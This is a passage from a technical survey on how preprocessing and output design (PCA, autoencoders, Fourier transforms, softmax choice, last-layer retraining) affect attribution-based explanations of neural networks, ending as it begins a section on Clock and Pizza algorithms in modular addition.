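### From components back to the original variables

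Suppose the data have d variables with means m, and V is the d × r matrix of loadings for the r components that the developer keeps. The columns of V have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. A case x has the component values z = Vᵀ(x − m), so if g is a network trained on z, the whole pipeline computes

f(x) = g(Vᵀ(x − m)).

Raising xᵢ by a small amount δ raises component k by Vᵢₖδ. Adding up the effects over the components gives

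∂f/∂xᵢ = Σₖ Vᵢₖ · ∂g/∂zₖ, or ∇f(x) = V∇g(z).

This gradient is exact, and it costs only one extra matrix multiplication.

The sum matters because a variable's effects through different components can cancel. For example, if z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, z₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ and g = 4z₁ − 3z₂, then g simplifies to 5x₂. So x₁ has no effect, even though both components matter and x₁ has large loadings on both. An analyst who multiplied the absolute values of the gradients and loadings and then added the products would give x₁ an importance of 4.8 and x₂ 5.0.

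Integrated gradients also translate exactly, because a straight line between two cases is still a straight line in the components:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Σₖ Vᵢₖ ḡₖ,

where ḡₖ is the average of ∂g/∂zₖ along the line.

Salih argues that PCA makes medical models harder to explain. A component mixes measurements with different units, so its score has no clinical unit, and each measurement contributes to several components, so its total contribution is hard to determine. These problems affect explanations stated in components, but the formulas above convert such explanations back to the original units and add up each measurement's contributions across components. A clinician can therefore still get an explanation in terms of weight or blood pressure.

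### How many components to keep

Moving a case in the direction of a discarded component doesn't change the reduced input z, so the output doesn't change either. The gradient in that direction is therefore exactly zero, whatever the network has learned. A single variable rarely has a score of zero, though, because it usually has some loading on the components that remain.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ be two variables with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their first principal component, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, has 95% of the total variance, and their second, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, has the other 5%. The table gives the best linear prediction of two outcomes from one component or both.

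| Outcome | Components kept | Best prediction | Gradient | Variance missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (½, ½) | 5% |
| x₁ | 2 | x₁ | (1, 0) | 0% |
| x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | 100% |
| x₁ − x₂ | 2 | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | 0% |

When only x₁ affects the outcome, the explanation of a model with one component still attributes half the effect to x₂. This explanation is faithful to the model, because raising x₂ by 1 raises the model's output by ½. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know which variable drives the outcome.

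The last two rows show a worse problem. Developers commonly keep enough components to explain 95% of the variance, as Nguyen, Phan and colleagues do in *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* (2025). Here that rule would keep only the first component and discard everything that predicts the difference x₁ − x₂, because PCA ranks components by their variance in the inputs, regardless of how well they predict the outcome.

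Salih suggests that selecting variables may suit medicine better than PCA, but warns that selection can also hide information. For example, glucose and insulin are correlated, so a selection method might drop one as redundant. Preprocessing therefore determines how the two variables share credit, since PCA would split it between them, whereas selection gives the dropped variable no score.

The number of components also limits what an explanation can look like. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the r columns of V. With one component, the gradient maps of all images show the same pattern and differ only in strength and sign. With ten, each map is a weighted sum of ten fixed patterns, so some of what looks like a consistent strategy across images comes from the PCA.

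### Why Shapley values don't translate through loadings

Squared loadings don't correctly divide a component's Shapley value among the original variables, even though they add up to 1. For example, let z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and f = z₁², with a baseline of zero. At the point (2, 0), f equals 2, and z₁ receives all of it. The squared loadings are both ½, so each variable would get 1, but x₂ is at its baseline and should get 0.

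If we calculate the Shapley values from x₁ and x₂ directly, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 0. Setting x₁ to 2 raises the output from 0 to 2. x₂ is already at its baseline, so adding it changes nothing. Both divisions add up to 2, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the error.

| Case (x₁, x₂) | Score of z₁ | Divided by squared loadings | Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
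| (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 2) | 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

The component has the same value and score in all three cases, so no rule that uses only scores and loadings can be right for all of them. A rule that also uses the values of x₁ and x₂ can't always be right either. At (2, 1), the functions ReLU(√2z₁ − 2) and √2z₁/3 both output 1, and z₁ gets the whole score in both, but the Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are (½, ½) for the first function and (⅔, ⅓) for the second.

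Mapping SHAP scores back through the loadings is only approximate because the two calculations remove different things. Removing z₁ from the case (2, 0) while keeping z₂ produces (1, −1), in which both variables have changed. Nguyen and colleagues also say that the mapping is approximate, but they attribute this to the information that PCA discards. In the example, the mapping is still approximate when PCA discards nothing, because f ignores the second component and keeping it leaves all the numbers the same.

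### Explaining the whole pipeline

As with encoded categories, the remedy is to explain the preprocessing and the network together, in terms of the original variables. SHAP, LIME and masking then change x, recalculate z and record the output. The PCA loadings are fixed after training, so changing x changes z but not the PCA. This contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' argument that PCA interferes with such methods because changing the inputs affects the PCA itself.

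They propose using the PCA loadings as the weights of the network's first layer, freezing that layer for 30 epochs, and then training the whole network for another 170. They point out that a network whose first layer stayed frozen would be equivalent to one trained on the components. Implementation-invariant methods would therefore give both networks the same scores in the original variables, so the frozen layer makes the explanation more convenient without changing it. Once the first layer is trained too, it can use directions that PCA would have discarded. The explanation may then change because the network computes a different function.

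They illustrate the benefit on a heart disease dataset with 44 variables and 267 patients. For their network, KernelSHAP ranks the original variables. For the network trained on components, it ranks the components, and a heatmap shows how the components relate to the original variables. The second explanation is harder to read, but KernelSHAP could have ranked the original variables for that network too.

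Explaining the pipeline with Shapley values takes more computation. An exact calculation covers 1,024 sets for ten components but about 18 trillion for 44 variables. In practice, the user has to approximate the values for 44 variables, which takes more samples or gives noisier results. Gradients and integrated gradients avoid this extra computation.

The second problem comes from correlated variables, which are often the reason for using PCA. With the correlation of 0.9 from above, replacing x₂ with a random value from another case raises the variance of the second component from 0.1 to 1. SHAP would then evaluate the network far outside its training data. If the developer has discarded that component, however, the network never receives these extreme values, so reducing the dimension can also keep implausible inputs from affecting an explanation.

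SHAP can instead replace absent variables with values that usually occur with the others, but this may give very different attributions. Sarpong and Commey warn that for perfectly correlated variables the Shapley values under the two conventions can differ by an arbitrary factor, so anyone reporting them has to state which convention they used. For example, if a network computes f = x₁ on data where x₂ always equals x₁ and the mean is zero, then at (1, 1) independent replacement gives (1, 0) and conditional replacement gives (½, ½). The second result looks like the explanation of a model trained on one component, even though this network doesn't use x₂.

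Conditional replacement requires a model of how the variables depend on each other, and PCA can provide one. In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, Takeishi (2019) uses probabilistic PCA to calculate the conditional values exactly. He explains the reconstruction error, which is the distance between a case and the version rebuilt from its retained components. This is useful because a network trained on those components doesn't receive the part of the case that was discarded. If only z₁ remains, the cases (2, 0) and (1, 1) get the same prediction, although the first is unusual for two highly correlated variables. Explaining the reconstruction error could reveal the difference.

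### Passing scores back through a series of models

Chen, Lundberg and Lee developed a faster approximation for pipelines in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021). Their rule divides the score of each of the last model's inputs by that input's change from its baseline to get a score per unit of change. It then multiplies this by the contributions of the earlier model's inputs to that change and adds up the results.

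In the example at (2, 0), z₁ has a score of 2, and x₁ accounts for all of its √2 increase. The rule therefore gives x₁ a score of (2/√2) · √2 = 2 and x₂ a score of 0, which is correct. But for ReLU(√2z₁ − 2) at (2, 1), it gives (⅔, ⅓) instead of the true Shapley values of (½, ½), because it divides the credit in proportion to how much each input changes z₁ and ignores the threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on a pipeline that fed a convolutional network's features into gradient-boosted trees and recognised handwritten zeros with 99.8% accuracy. The rule was about ten times faster than methods that treat the pipeline as a black box. When they removed the top 10% of pixels, it outperformed KernelSHAP and LIME and did about as well as the best sampling method. They note that the rule isn't implementation invariant, and recommend it more for debugging and generating hypotheses than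 for high-stakes decisions.

The method also works when different organisations own the models. In a simulated lending example, a bank's model uses a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. Explaining only the bank's model would show an applicant that the two scores matter, but not what they are based on. With the propagation rule, the bank sends each company the attribution for its score, and the company returns attributions for the original data without revealing its model. The bank and the companies must all use the same set of baselines.

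A developer who only wants to make a long list of scores readable can keep all the inputs and group the scores afterwards. Chen and colleagues did this for networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer stage from gene activity. They added up the scores of genes in the same biological pathway and adjusted for genes that belong to several pathways. The network can still use every gene, unlike a network trained on a few components.

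### Rewriting a trained network

To explain an existing network in terms of principal components, one can add a layer in front that converts the components back into the original variables. Hahn and colleagues used this layer, which they call an inverse PCA layer, to measure interactions between uncorrelated inputs. If V contains all the components, the extended network computes f(m + Vz), which equals f(x) for every case. Its gradient with respect to z is Vᵀ∇f(x), and multiplying by V recovers the original gradient exactly.

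They chose this approach because training on components would have produced a different network. For convolutional networks, this is true even if no components are discarded, because a convolution combines neighbouring pixels, and neighbouring components don't correspond to neighbouring places in the image. A fully connected first layer can absorb the change of variables in its weights, so the network can represent the same functions with either input, though training may still produce a different one.

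If V contains only some of the components, the layer rebuilds an approximate input and the output may change. Consider f = x₁x₂ at (2, 0), keeping only z₁. The rebuilt input is (1, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1. *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (2021) describes a correction, which adds the missing part of the input back as a constant:

f′(z) = f(T⁻¹(z) + e), with e = x − T⁻¹(T(x)).

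Here T is the transformation and T⁻¹ is its approximate inverse. In the example, e is (1, −1), so the network receives (2, 0) again. But the choice of e affects the scores. When z₁ is set to a baseline of zero, the network receives e alone and outputs −1, so the score of z₁ is 0 − (−1) = 1. This score measures what z₁ adds to the rest of the input rather than the difference from a zero input.

The correction is part of TRIM, a method Singh, Ha and colleagues introduced in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (2020). They trained a network to estimate the density of matter in the universe from simulated maps of mass. They then explained its estimates in terms of spatial frequencies to check whether it relied on physical structure or on flaws in the simulation. The most important frequencies corresponded to galaxy clusters, which are known to be sensitive to the density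 of matter.

They also tested the approach on 500 simulated datasets in which a single frequency determined the correct label. Integrated gradients, SHAP and DeepLIFT each failed to rank that frequency first about 4% of the time, compared with 0.4% for contextual decomposition, the method they preferred.

### Frequencies instead of time points

A Fourier transform describes a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It discards no information, so rewriting a network in terms of frequencies is only a change of variables. For a signal with two values, the Fourier transform is their sum and difference, up to scaling. The earlier change of variables that turned the scores (3, −1) into (0, 2) was therefore also a Fourier explanation.

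Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues extended LRP in this way in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023). They place two layers in front of a trained network, one that converts the signal into frequencies and one that converts it back. If frequency k supplies the amount cₖₙ of the signal value xₙ, and that value has relevance Rₙ, the relevance of the frequency is

Rₖ = Σₙ (cₖₙ / xₙ) · Rₙ.

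The total relevance stays the same. The calculation needs only the existing LRP scores, so it adds almost no cost.

In one experiment, a network was trained to detect which of four frequencies were present in a signal of 2,560 values. The LRP scores of the individual time points were spread almost evenly over the signal, so it was impossible to see what the network had learned. When the relevance was expressed in terms of frequencies instead, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the correct ones.

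They also divided the signal into short windows, which shows when each frequency matters but makes similar frequencies harder to separate. The table gives the share of positive relevance that falls on the correct frequencies. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave the same results as LRP.

| Length of signal analysed at once | LRP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Whole signal | 0.94 | 0.51 |
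| Half | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Quarter | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tenth | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Every row used the same network, so only the choice of variables for the explanation made the LRP scores less precise.

A change of variables can also reveal a fault in the network. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to recognise spoken digits after adding low-pitched noise to every zero in the training data. The network then classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. In the time domain, the only clue was some relevance in the silent parts of the recording. In the frequency domain, the relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

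Their evidence for a similar fault in a heartbeat classifier is weaker. For 44.3% of the recordings, the highest relevance fell on frequency zero, which is the signal's average level. They conclude that the classifier ignores the features cardiologists use. But the LRP rules they build on implicitly compare the signal with zero, so if a signal had a high average, frequency zero would get a large score even if the output depended only slightly on that average. Shifting the recordings up or down and measuring the change in the predictions would be a more direct test.

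Training a network on frequencies instead of raw recordings can change its explanations. Vielhaben and colleagues compared a network that classified speakers as male or female from raw recordings with one of the same architecture trained on the strength of each frequency. The second network had less information, because the strengths leave out how the waves line up in time, but it was more accurate (98% against 92%). The researchers converted both networks' explanations to frequencies and found an average correlation of only 0.43 between them. The network trained on recordings used the main pitch of the voice and its overtones, while the other relied mostly on the main pitch.

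Both explanations are stated in the same variables, so a mismatch in variables can't explain why they differ. But without a comparison between random seeds, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the type of input.

Later methods, such as FreqRISE and FLEXtime, identify the frequencies that matter to a prediction without using the network's internal layers. According to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), FreqRISE masks frequencies at random, but it needs many samples and often produces noisy maps. FLEXtime learns which frequency bands to keep, but it assumes the important bands stay the same throughout the signal.

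### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the latent variables, and then reconstructs the input from them. The compressing half is the encoder E and the reconstructing half is the decoder D. For a network g trained on the latent variables, the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀ ∇g(E(x)),

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the latent variables with respect to the inputs. It has the same role as the loadings, but it changes from case to case. For example, if a latent variable is z = √(x₁² + x₂²), its derivatives are (0.6, 0.8) at (3, 4) and (0.8, 0.6) at (4, 3). No single table of loadings can therefore describe what a latent variable means.

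*Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (2023) maps which pixels in each image influence each latent variable. In one set of images from three classes, the same latent variable always captured a shortcut, a misleading clue to the correct label. In a set of retinal images, a large trimmed area in one image affected the latent variables. Most of these variables still behaved as expected, but the effect of the trimming was harder to recognise.

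*Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems* (2021) explains an existing network in terms of latent variables by placing the decoder in front of it. The decoder is the nonlinear counterpart of the inverse PCA layer, but its reconstruction is usually imperfect, as *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) points out. The scores then explain the network's output for the reconstruction, which may differ from its output for the original image. Adding the reconstruction error back, as in TRIM, removes this difference for the image being explained.

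Reducing the inputs first doesn't help if the decoder can't produce the feature that the network relies on. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) explains chest X-ray classifiers by changing the latent variables and decoding the result, so that a doctor can see the image change as the prediction does. The paper acknowledges that a decoder that isn't expressive enough will misrepresent the features that the classifier uses. If the decoder blurred out small nodules, for instance, changing the latent variables couldn't show that the classifier depended on them.

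The reduction itself may also need an explanation. In *Why Here and Not There?* (2022), Artelt, Schulz and Hammer look for a small change to an input that would move it to a different position after reduction by PCA, an autoencoder or other methods. They simulated a fault in one of 29 pressure sensors in a water network, which made the measurements stand out in a two-dimensional plot. Moving those points back to normal required the largest changes in the faulty sensor's readings.

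Such explanations are not unique, because many cases reduce to the same point. In the case (2, 0), reducing either x₁ or x₂ by 2 lowers z₁ from √2 to 0. Artelt and colleagues therefore look for several explanations that change different variables. Their method requires a formula for mapping new cases, which the standard version of t-SNE, a popular tool for plotting data, doesn't have. Without one, the pipeline can't process a changed input, so none of the methods in this section can explain the pipeline in terms of the original variables.

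### Does reduction make explanations more stable?

There are reasons to expect that PCA makes explanations more stable across random seeds. The equally accurate mixtures of two correlated inputs in an earlier section, ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂, can be rewritten as

(z₁ + (2a − 1)z₂)/√2,

so they differ only in how they use the second component. When the correlation is 0.99, that component has 0.5% of the variance, and the data do little to determine its weight. Discarding it forces every network to treat the two inputs alike. Retrained networks then agree more, but only because the preprocessing has settled the question of which input matters.

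Part of the gain in stability would also come simply from having fewer dimensions. In r dimensions, two unrelated gradients have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√r, ignoring the sign. This is 0.04 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 0.32 for ten components. Converting back to pixels with the PCA loadings preserves angles, so the similarity stays at 0.32. A comparison of stability with and without PCA would have to account for this difference.

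Autoencoders could have the opposite effect, because they add a second training run with its own seed. Two autoencoders may reconstruct images equally well but have different latent variables, so a score for latent variable 7 in one has no counterpart in the other. PCA is more reproducible, although components with nearly equal variance can change considerably if the data change slightly. Converting the explanations back to the original variables before comparing them removes differences due only to such relabelling.

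Searches of arXiv found no experiment that retrained networks from several seeds with and without dimension reduction and compared the stability of their explanations. Nguyen and colleagues call their method's explanations more stable but didn't measure stability. They repeated most of their training experiments ten times, but used the repetitions only to average performance.

The closest experiment groups numerical inputs into ranges, which leaves the number of variables unchanged. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that the SHAP and LIME scores changed less as the number of ranges increased. With three ranges of equal width, the SHAP scores changed by almost the same amount for three seeds (0.0516 to 0.0517). This change was larger than the paper's estimate of the noise in SHAP. A study of PCA would need the same kind of comparison.

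## What happens when the outputs are reduced or the output layer is changed?

Networks that replace slow scientific simulations often predict thousands of related numbers, such as the values on a map. Developers can shorten the list of outputs with PCA, as they can with inputs. In *SPECULATOR* (2019), a network predicts the component scores of a simulated galaxy spectrum, and a matrix multiplication rebuilds the spectrum from them. *Probabilistic neural network-based reduced-order surrogate for fluid flows* (2020), by Fukami, Maulik and colleagues, uses a similar approach for fluid flows and sea surface temperatures. In *Advancing Predictive Understanding of Terrestrial Ecosystem through Machine Learning*, Lu reports that only five components contain 97% of the information in 42,660 simulated values of plants' carbon uptake.

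An explanation of a component score shows how the inputs affect a spatial pattern rather than the value at a single location. If a component describes warm seas in the east and cool seas in the west, an input with a positive score in the explanation strengthens that contrast by raising the predicted temperature in the east and lowering it in the west.

Explaining a single output can give a very different result from explaining a summary of many outputs, even for the same network. *Feature Importance in a Deep Learning Climate Emulator* explains forecasts of sea surface temperature at chosen places and finds that each forecast depends mainly on a small neighbourhood around its place. The score of an ocean-wide pattern is a weighted sum of the forecasts at places across the ocean, so its explanation would cover much of the ocean.

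The choice of output also limits how widely a finding applies. Yao and Yang (2025), in *Deep learning the sources of MJO predictability*, trained a network to forecast indices of the Madden-Julian oscillation, a planetary-scale pattern of tropical rainfall. Large-scale patterns dominated the network's internal features, and networks that received only large-scale signals forecast the indices equally well. But the indices describe a large-scale pattern, so the result might not hold for a network that forecasts rainfall in one town.

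### Recombining attributions

Let aₖ(x) be the network's score for component k, uₖₚ the loading of location p on that component, and mₚ the location's mean. The rebuilt value is

yₚ(x) = mₚ + Σₖ uₖₚ aₖ(x).

If an attribution method is linear in the output, the score of input i for location p is therefore

Aᵢ(yₚ) = Σₖ uₖₚ Aᵢ(aₖ).

Gradients are linear because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so integrated gradients are linear too. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) notes that linearity is one of the four properties that together define Shapley values. Linearity requires using the same baseline or background data for every component.

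The formula is exact for the rebuilt value, but the original simulation also contains the discarded components. *Design and optimization of neural networks for multifidelity cosmological emulation* (2025) keeps enough components to leave less than 0.001% of the variance unexplained. A place that varies little contributes almost nothing to the total variance, so with a looser limit such as 5%, the retained components could miss most of its variation.

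The next table gives the attributions of two inputs for two components, and the recombined attributions for two locations, P and Q. The loadings are 0.8 and 0.6 at P, and 0.8 and −0.6 at Q.

| Input | Component 1 | Component 2 | Location P | Location Q | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −3 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At P, the effects of input A partly cancel, so its attribution is 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.4. Adding absolute values gives 5.0 at both locations, which is correct for Q but more than three times the correct value for P. Absolute saliency maps lack the signs needed to combine them correctly.

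Rankings don't recombine either. Input A has the larger effect on both components, but B has the larger effect at P.

Grad-CAM fails because its last step sets negative values to zero. Suppose that before this step, the maps for the two components have the values 4 and −3 at some position. The correct value for location P is 1.4, but after the last step the maps contain 4 and 0, which combine to 3.2. The earlier steps are linear, so the user can combine the maps first and then set negative values to zero.

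All this requires the output to be rebuilt linearly from the components. If the components describe the logarithm of a spectrum, or a decoder network rebuilds the output, the chain rule still converts gradients for the components into gradients for the output, but integrated gradients and Shapley values generally can't be converted this way.

### The arbitrary sign of a component

The sign of a PCA component is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of all its loadings and scores leaves the rebuilt data unchanged. One run might therefore give an input an attribution of 4 for a component whose loading at some output location is 0.8, and another might give it −4 with a loading of −0.8. The input contributes 3.2 at that location in both runs. But the two explanations of the component would have a correlation of −1 and an average of zero, even though the networks are identical.

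If all runs share one PCA, the signs of the components are consistent. If each run fits its own, the researcher has to flip components where needed to match a reference before comparing explanations. A common convention makes the largest loading positive, but this can fail when two loadings of opposite sign are almost equally large. Comparing the recombined attributions for locations avoids the sign problem and also works when components with similar variance swap places.

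One version of the cosmological emulator fits a separate PCA for each redshift, which corresponds to a period in the history of the universe. "Component 1" can then be a different pattern in each period, so explanations of it aren't directly comparable across periods.

### Explaining a land model by its patterns

Dagon, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) explained networks with reduced outputs in *A machine learning approach to emulation and biophysical parameter estimation*. They ran a global model of vegetation and soil 100 times, varying six of its parameters. They then trained one network to predict maps of carbon uptake from the parameters and another to predict maps of latent heat flux, the heat that evaporating water carries away. Each network predicted three component scores, which represented over 95% of the spatial variance.

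The study used two explanation methods. Permutation importance shuffles one parameter's values across the simulations and measures how much the prediction error rises. Partial dependence sets one parameter to a series of values and plots the average prediction at each.

The maximum conductance of plant segments, which limits how easily water moves through a plant, was the dominant parameter for the first component of carbon uptake, a mainly tropical pattern. Its influence was greatest at the low end of its range. Three parameters, including this conductance, were important for the first component of latent heat flux. Other parameters mattered for the later components, so a parameter that seems unimportant for the first component may still control carbon uptake in a particular region.

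Partial dependence is an average of predictions, so the curves for the components recombine into a curve for any location. Permutation importances don't recombine this way because they use squared errors. The squared error at a location includes products of the errors in different components, and the importances of the individual components don't contain those products.

Over the whole map, however, the products cancel because the loading patterns are perpendicular. A parameter's importance for the total squared error is therefore a weighted sum of its importances for the components. Dagon and colleagues scaled the component scores to equal variance, so each component's weight is proportional to the variance it explains. A component that explains 80 times as much variance as another gets 80 times the weight.

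The scaling also affects what the networks learn. The third component of carbon uptake explains only about 1% of the variance, but an error in its score counted as much in training as an equal error in the first component's score. Training on errors in the rebuilt map would give less weight to errors in the third component, and the network might learn a different function.

The form of the output can also affect accuracy. *A neural network emulator for the Lyman-α 1D flux power spectrum* (2023) describes a network that predicted principal components and was trained on the curve rebuilt from them. This network was less accurate than one whose outputs described a polynomial fit to the same curve.

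### Before or after the softmax

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a number, its logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

y_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

A user can explain either the logit or the probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) notes that Grad-CAM originally used logits but some implementations use probabilities. *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2020) starts LRP from the logit.

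The derivative that Lerma and Lucas give can be rearranged as

∇y_c = y_c Σₖ≠c yₖ (∇z_c − ∇zₖ).

The gradient of a logit shows what raises the score of one class, while the gradient of a probability shows what favours that class over its rivals, with the most probable rivals weighted most. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the same formula holds for Grad-CAM maps before their negative values are set to zero. Subtracting the rival classes' maps can remove regions that belong to another class, such as a second animal in the photograph.

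For example, networks P and Q both distinguish cats from dogs. In P, the cat logit is 2x₁ and the dog logit is 0. Q adds 3x₂ to both logits, which doesn't change the probabilities. The table gives the gradients at (1, 1).

| Output explained | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Cat probability | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |
| Cat logit minus dog logit | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

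In network Q, x₂ is the most important input for the cat logit, but it has no effect on the probability of a cat. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could produce a pair of networks like P and Q. They argue that integrated gradients must therefore be applied to probabilities if the scores are not to depend on how the model is built. But integrated gradients are still implementation invariant when applied to logits. P and Q get different scores because their logits are different functions, even though their probabilities are the same.

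A disadvantage of probabilities is that their gradients are small when the network is confident. At x₁ = 3, the probability of a cat is 0.998 and its gradient with respect to x₁ is only 0.005. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, partly because the training loss depends directly on the probability of the correct class. They say logits may work better for methods that are prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM.

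They also suggest using the logarithm of the probability, but it rarely made a noticeable difference in their preliminary tests. For gradients and Grad-CAM, this is expected because the gradient of log y_c is the gradient of y_c divided by y_c, so the two maps are identical after rescaling. The maps can differ for methods that combine gradients from several inputs, because y_c changes between those inputs.

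Explaining the difference between two logits avoids both the shared term and the vanishing gradient, but the user has to choose a second class for comparison. The difference is linear in the logits, so its integrated gradients or Shapley values are those of one class minus those of the other.

### Retraining only the last layer

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, tested how the last layer affects explanations when the rest of the network stays the same. They froze ResNet-50 networks pretrained in different ways, by themselves or by others, and trained only a new linear layer to classify ImageNet photographs, using two losses. Cross-entropy compares the softmax probabilities with the correct class. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, with its own probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

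The explanations were tested on images of different classes arranged in a grid, and the logit of each class was explained. The localisation score is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the image of that class. A map spread evenly over a two-by-two grid would score 25%. The table gives the results for LRP. DINO, MoCov2 and BYOL are methods of pretraining without labels.

| Pretraining | Accuracy, cross-entropy (%) | Accuracy, binary (%) | Localisation, cross-entropy (%) | Localisation, binary (%) |
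|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 71.2 | 70.6 | 52 | 92 |
| MoCov2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | 70.1 | 69.3 | 48 | 66 |
| With labels | 75.5 | 75.6 | 9 | 32 |

For CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, localisation rose from 19% to 51%. Integrated gradients and LIME also improved. Grad-CAM and gradient times input improved on the network pretrained with labels, but not consistently on the others. In vision transformers, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the explanation method and the pretraining.

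Gairola and colleagues suggest that the cause is the freedom to add the same term to every logit. They constructed two last layers that give identical probabilities and losses but LRP localisation scores of 65.7% and 11.9%. Networks P and Q show how this happens. At (1, 1), gradient times input gives x₁ all the positive attribution for the cat logit in P but only 40% in Q. Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom. For example, if an image contains neither animal and has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, network Q's dog logit of 3 becomes a probability of 0.95, which the loss penalises heavily.

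The constructed pair proves such a difference is possible, but not that training produces it. Under cross-entropy, the errors y_c − t_c, where t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the classes' weight vectors. Any shared term must come from the initial weights, and a penalty on large weights would shrink it.

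Another explanation is that cross-entropy only requires the correct class to score higher than the others. If the weight vectors average to zero, a feature that lowers some logits must raise others, so features in an image of a dog can receive positive attribution for many unrelated classes. Binary cross-entropy can lower the logits of all the wrong classes at once. Subtracting the average logit from each cross-entropy logit before computing attributions would help distinguish the two explanations, because it removes any term the logits share.

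The retrained layers also compute different functions, so higher localisation doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful explanation. With cross-entropy, the logit for one class may depend on the other images in the grid, and a faithful map should show this. Gairola and colleagues also measured how stable the predictions were when they removed the least important pixels. In this test, binary cross-entropy gave consistently better results for ordinary networks only with LRP.

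The type of output layer also affects explanations. For DINO, replacing the linear layer with three B-cos layers, which encourage weights to align with their inputs, raised the localisation of integrated gradients from 70% to 89% and the model's accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. Ordinary layers with ReLU also improved accuracy but often reduced localisation, so adding layers does not by itself improve localisation.

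Pretraining can affect explanations as much as the training of the last layer does, although Gairola and colleagues conclude that it matters much less. Changing the loss changed LRP localisation by 18 to 40 percentage points. Between DINO, MoCov2 and BYOL, localisation differed by only 4 points under cross-entropy, which fits their conclusion, but by 26 points under binary cross-entropy, and by 60 if we include the network pretrained with labels.

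## Do design choices change the algorithm that internal analysis finds?

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network by describing what its units and layers compute, whereas attributions score its inputs. Researchers often test mechanistic methods on modular addition because the task is simple and they can list every possible input. The network receives two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and has to add them, starting again from 0 when the sum reaches p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

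Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task with p = 59. Each network learned an embedding (a list of numbers) for each of the 59 inputs and produced a logit for each of the 59 possible answers. Perfectly accurate networks used different algorithms depending on their design.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Both main algorithms place the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The Clock algorithm then adds the angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. A network that stores positions as coordinates needs multiplication to add angles, because cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v. Attention layers can multiply because they add up embeddings using weights that also depend on the inputs.

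The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, at half the answer's angle. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

| Numbers | Answer | Sum of the angles | Line of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.71 |
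| 10 and 3 | 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 240° | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 300° | none | 0 |

Numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines meet, so the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle t. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value: |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

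If neighbouring numbers are an angle w apart, the two algorithms give answer c the logits

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Networks compensate for it by using several circles with different angles w, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. A Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three. A Clock network reached 100% with three circles.

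### What determines the algorithm

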